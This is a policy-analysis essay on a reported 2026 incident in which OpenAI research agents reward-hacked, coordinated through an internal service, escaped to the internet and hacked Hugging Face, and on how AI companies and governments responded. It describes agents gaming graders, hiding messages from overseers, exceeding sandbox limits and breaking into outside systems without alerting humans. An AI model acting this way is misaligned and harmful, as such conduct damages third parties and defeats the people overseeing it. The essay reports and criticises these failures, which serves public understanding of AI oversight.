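OpenAI invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated with the help of a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, because they believed it would also check how they had got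 their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check.

This was reward hacking, as when a coding agent writes easy tests for itself, and training had encouraged it. OpenAI found that in one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the hidden original instead. It got a high score, so training reinforced the habit. Cheating became more common during the research model's training. When the agents later attacked Hugging Face, at most six considered alerting a human, and none did, according to KMXT's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

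### Ten weeks of warnings

The market argument expects small failures to come before large ones. Here they did, as OpenAI's own chronology shows.

- **8 May:** An agent in training tries to get onto the internet through the internal service, and fails.
- **13 May:** Other agents begin using the service to exchange messages.
- **26 May:** Agents reach the internet. At about this time, a team at OpenAI notices some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet use.
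- **27 June:** A security alarm goes off. Staff trace it to agents in the hacking test and decide that they need not stop the test.
- **5 July:** The service has crashed under the agents' activity. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and block the routes they had used.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes the tests.
- **8 July:** Agents find a new way to exchange messages, and some get onto the internet again.

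OpenAI's repair in early July lasted about a day. It closed the particular holes the agents had used, but the agents still tended to look for others. The pessimists of 2019 had expected developers to make this kind of repair. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages, and it concedes that it could have acted sooner on some early signs.

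Outsiders could not see these warnings, so they could not press the company to respond. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, and on 21 July it told the public what had happened.

OpenAI's customers had better protection than people outside the company who didn't use its products. The company sells a coding product in which a second model can review risky actions before the first one takes them. In early experiments, OpenAI found that this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the attempts it tested. Testing raw hacking ability is a good reason to remove some safeguards, but not to monitor the agents less closely. Before July, OpenAI had monitored its models' written reasoning mainly in its own staff's coding, and less in research of this kind. A company that responds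 to its customers would protect its products first, but its research systems can also harm people who aren't customers.

### OpenAI's plan and what it cost

In August OpenAI published a plan to strengthen the barriers around its research systems, increase monitoring, improve alignment training, and respond faster to alarms. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

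Barriers, monitoring and quick responses limit the actions open to a badly behaved agent. Only the alignment training would change what it tries to do, and that training is the hardest of these measures to check.

OpenAI also gave up time and computing power. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost only $4 million to $15 million.

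OpenAI paused partly because of the attack and partly because its models had become more capable. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Nobody can say how long OpenAI would have paused for either reason alone.

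METR could not judge whether the plan would work. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which decided what dates they would cover and could remove confidential information from their report. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the proposed repairs. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It says its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

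### From the employees' letter to the White House

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted to be able to slow down later, and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

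The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This situation is the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Altman said that OpenAI helped write the statement, so it was more than a staff protest against management.

Other companies then found that their agents had done similar things. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures. On 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a case of its own on 5 August. Google admitted in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

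Constantin reported on 19 August that Anthropic at first saw no need to slow down. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks because of its own incidents. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and they show how little outsiders can tell about training from what a company says at the time.

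The whole industry faced calls to slow down in September. On the 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no lab should keep scaling up at maximum speed (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Politicians from both parties responded.

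On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. He said that limiting speed would require companies to coordinate.

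Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. He also told Fortune that OpenAI would postpone its public offering until 2027, citing safety. The delay may spare managers some pressure from new shareholders while they decide how fast to develop AI, but it does not itself make any model safer.

Later that month OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 28 September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, has said the company moved 5–10% of its computing power to safety. That would be a large amount, but the new monitoring could account for much of it. A system that adds 20% to the computing power needed for a quarter to a half of all work would by itself use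 an extra 5–10% of the total.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary, 308-word accord at the White House. They agreed that developers of advanced AI should follow safety procedures and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, but the accord contains no penalties. KSL reported that the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies complied. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden had at least specified tests and reports. Because the accord does not limit speed, Gan's model predicts no slowdown from it.

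### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.

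Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause could be expensive, since recent models bring in most of the company's revenue. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The company had also fixed over 18,000 security faults in its internal systems.

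Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, that delay would lose it about half of its lead.

But the delay is small compared with how much the work has sped up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model, but even if it had stopped all of this work for six weeks, a year at the new speed would still produce as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old one.

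Anthropic also introduced a rule for new models that advance the frontier. For 14 days after it trains such a model, it will not use the model for research on making later ones more capable. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build its successor. If Anthropic produced a new generation every ten weeks, the wait would lengthen the cycle by a fifth at most, and by less in practice, because older models can continue the research. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei regards the rule as a small first step and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

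### Releases, resignations and dismissals

Most companies kept releasing models through the autumn. Google brought out four versions of Gemini 4, the last on 18 November. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but by November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. Meta had been speeding up in August while OpenAI slowed down, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI may have fixed what worried its researchers, so releasing a new model doesn't prove it was careless. Still, given these releases, the industry was probably not pacing itself.

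David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on 12 major releases, resigned in October. He thought the companies were not nearly careful enough. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had not, to his knowledge, met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. The blogger Zvi quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI as calling the core of this criticism correct.

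A company could address part of Robinson's complaint by spending money to hire engineers from airlines and power plants. His other complaint is harder to address. He told an interviewer that alignment is a scientific problem, and that the companies lack knowledge of how to do it, not resources or effort. If he is right, moving 100 people to alignment work is sensible but doesn't guarantee a result.

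In the same month, three researchers said OpenAI had dismissed them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the dismissals were fair, they may have made other employees more hesitant to report problems, and employees were the ones who noticed the early signs in May.

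Some critics think the proposals mainly protect the companies that make them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules for advanced developers would let established firms write the terms and shut out newcomers.

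A leading company does gain if everyone has to slow down together, because it keeps its lead. That is a reason to examine the details of Amodei's proposals, but it doesn't make them bad. Western boat owners seem to have had a similar motive for supporting part of the steamboat law of 1852, which appears to have saved lives anyway. Some of Amodei's proposals would cost Anthropic money. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance with AI rules to protect companies from lawsuits.

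### Why the companies acted

Lost business is the weakest explanation. The attack did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data, and Hugging Face had the clearest grievance. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build defences against such attacks, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Competition mostly discouraged caution, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a disadvantage.

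Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise counts against the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for waiting. It does not show that they were rewarding safety, because the figure is not adjusted for the market's movement that day and a newly listed company's shares can jump for many reasons.

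Pressure from staff probably mattered more. AI researchers are scarce, and rivals compete to hire them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is a market force that works through workers rather than customers, much as dangerous factories have to pay higher wages. It depends on what researchers care about and whether they are free to speak. Amodei has an interest in believing that it works, because it is his main justification for building powerful AI.

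Coxon's resignation came four days before Amodei's first essay and may have affected its timing. The resignation can't explain OpenAI's first pause, which came in July. The employees' letter is also hard to read as pressure, since Amodei and Pachocki both signed it.

Fear of regulation, as an explanation, has a similar problem with timing. Altman was saying in July that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, and 15 states demanded an explanation only in August. By mid-September, a senator and more than 15 states were investigating. The accord came during this period, and companies may have hoped that a voluntary agreement would prevent a stricter one. But the president had rejected a slowdown, as Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and his administration preferred to let the industry police itself. The threat of regulation became more serious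 after the November midterms, because the new Congress will be more likely to restrict AI. Anthropic announced its largest concessions at the end of that month.

That leaves fear of catastrophe, the reason Amodei gave. He wrote that the attack had hurt nobody and done very little economic damage, but that he worried about what more capable agents would do. A firm responding only to its losses would have done far less. On 4 June, more than a month before the attack, Anthropic had also called for an international way to pause AI development. OpenAI's August pause was partly a response to Astra's test results, and Anthropic's November delay followed no incident. All of this fits Shah's recollection that people at DeepMind became more worried about safety when AI became more capable.

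The attack still mattered because it gave people a concrete example of what they feared. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the attack may have raised the companies' estimate of the danger without persuading any company to stop on its own. The companies have paused for weeks at a time and have asked governments to arrange any longer pauses.

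These explanations can all be partly true. The companies' public statements are poor evidence for choosing between them, because an executive who was mainly worried about lawsuits or recruitment would have good reason to cite concern for humanity instead.

### What outsiders can check

| Commitment | What people outside the company can see |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's postponed share sale | Everything, since a sale would be public |
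| Anthropic's pause in releases | Any new release, although Anthropic decides when to end the pause |
| Evaluators inside the companies | Whether they are there, but not how much they may look at |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Very little, unless evaluators check the internal records |
| Anthropic's transfers of staff | Very little, because Anthropic decides which jobs count as safety |
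| OpenAI's 5–10% of computing power | Nothing, without audited records of how it uses its chips |
| The White House accord | Whether a company says it has a monitoring team |

The commitments that would slow AI most are among the hardest to verify, so evaluators matter a great deal. METR showed how useful they can be at Anthropic, where it reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and reported a doubling of speed that no safety announcement would have revealed. But Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. In October, OpenAI was still completing its contracts with outside assessors.

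Outsiders also need to hear about failures. Researchers reported in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had been using a German website to exchange messages since May, and that OpenAI appeared to have known about it and said nothing. American companies have few legal duties to report such events. California requires them to report "critical" incidents, but the threshold for "critical" is high.

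Less than five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and early December, too short a time to show whether any of this will last. Coal mines stayed safer for a few years after a fatal accident before the effect wore off. Although reporters, states and the companies' own staff have paid close attention since July, Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators all the access the companies promised. Neither company has yet had to keep its promises through a year of little scrutiny or after losing the lead to a less careful rival. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether it has done enough to begin training. Since the company sets the standard itself, starting on time could mean either that it spent the six weeks well or that taking longer would have cost too much.
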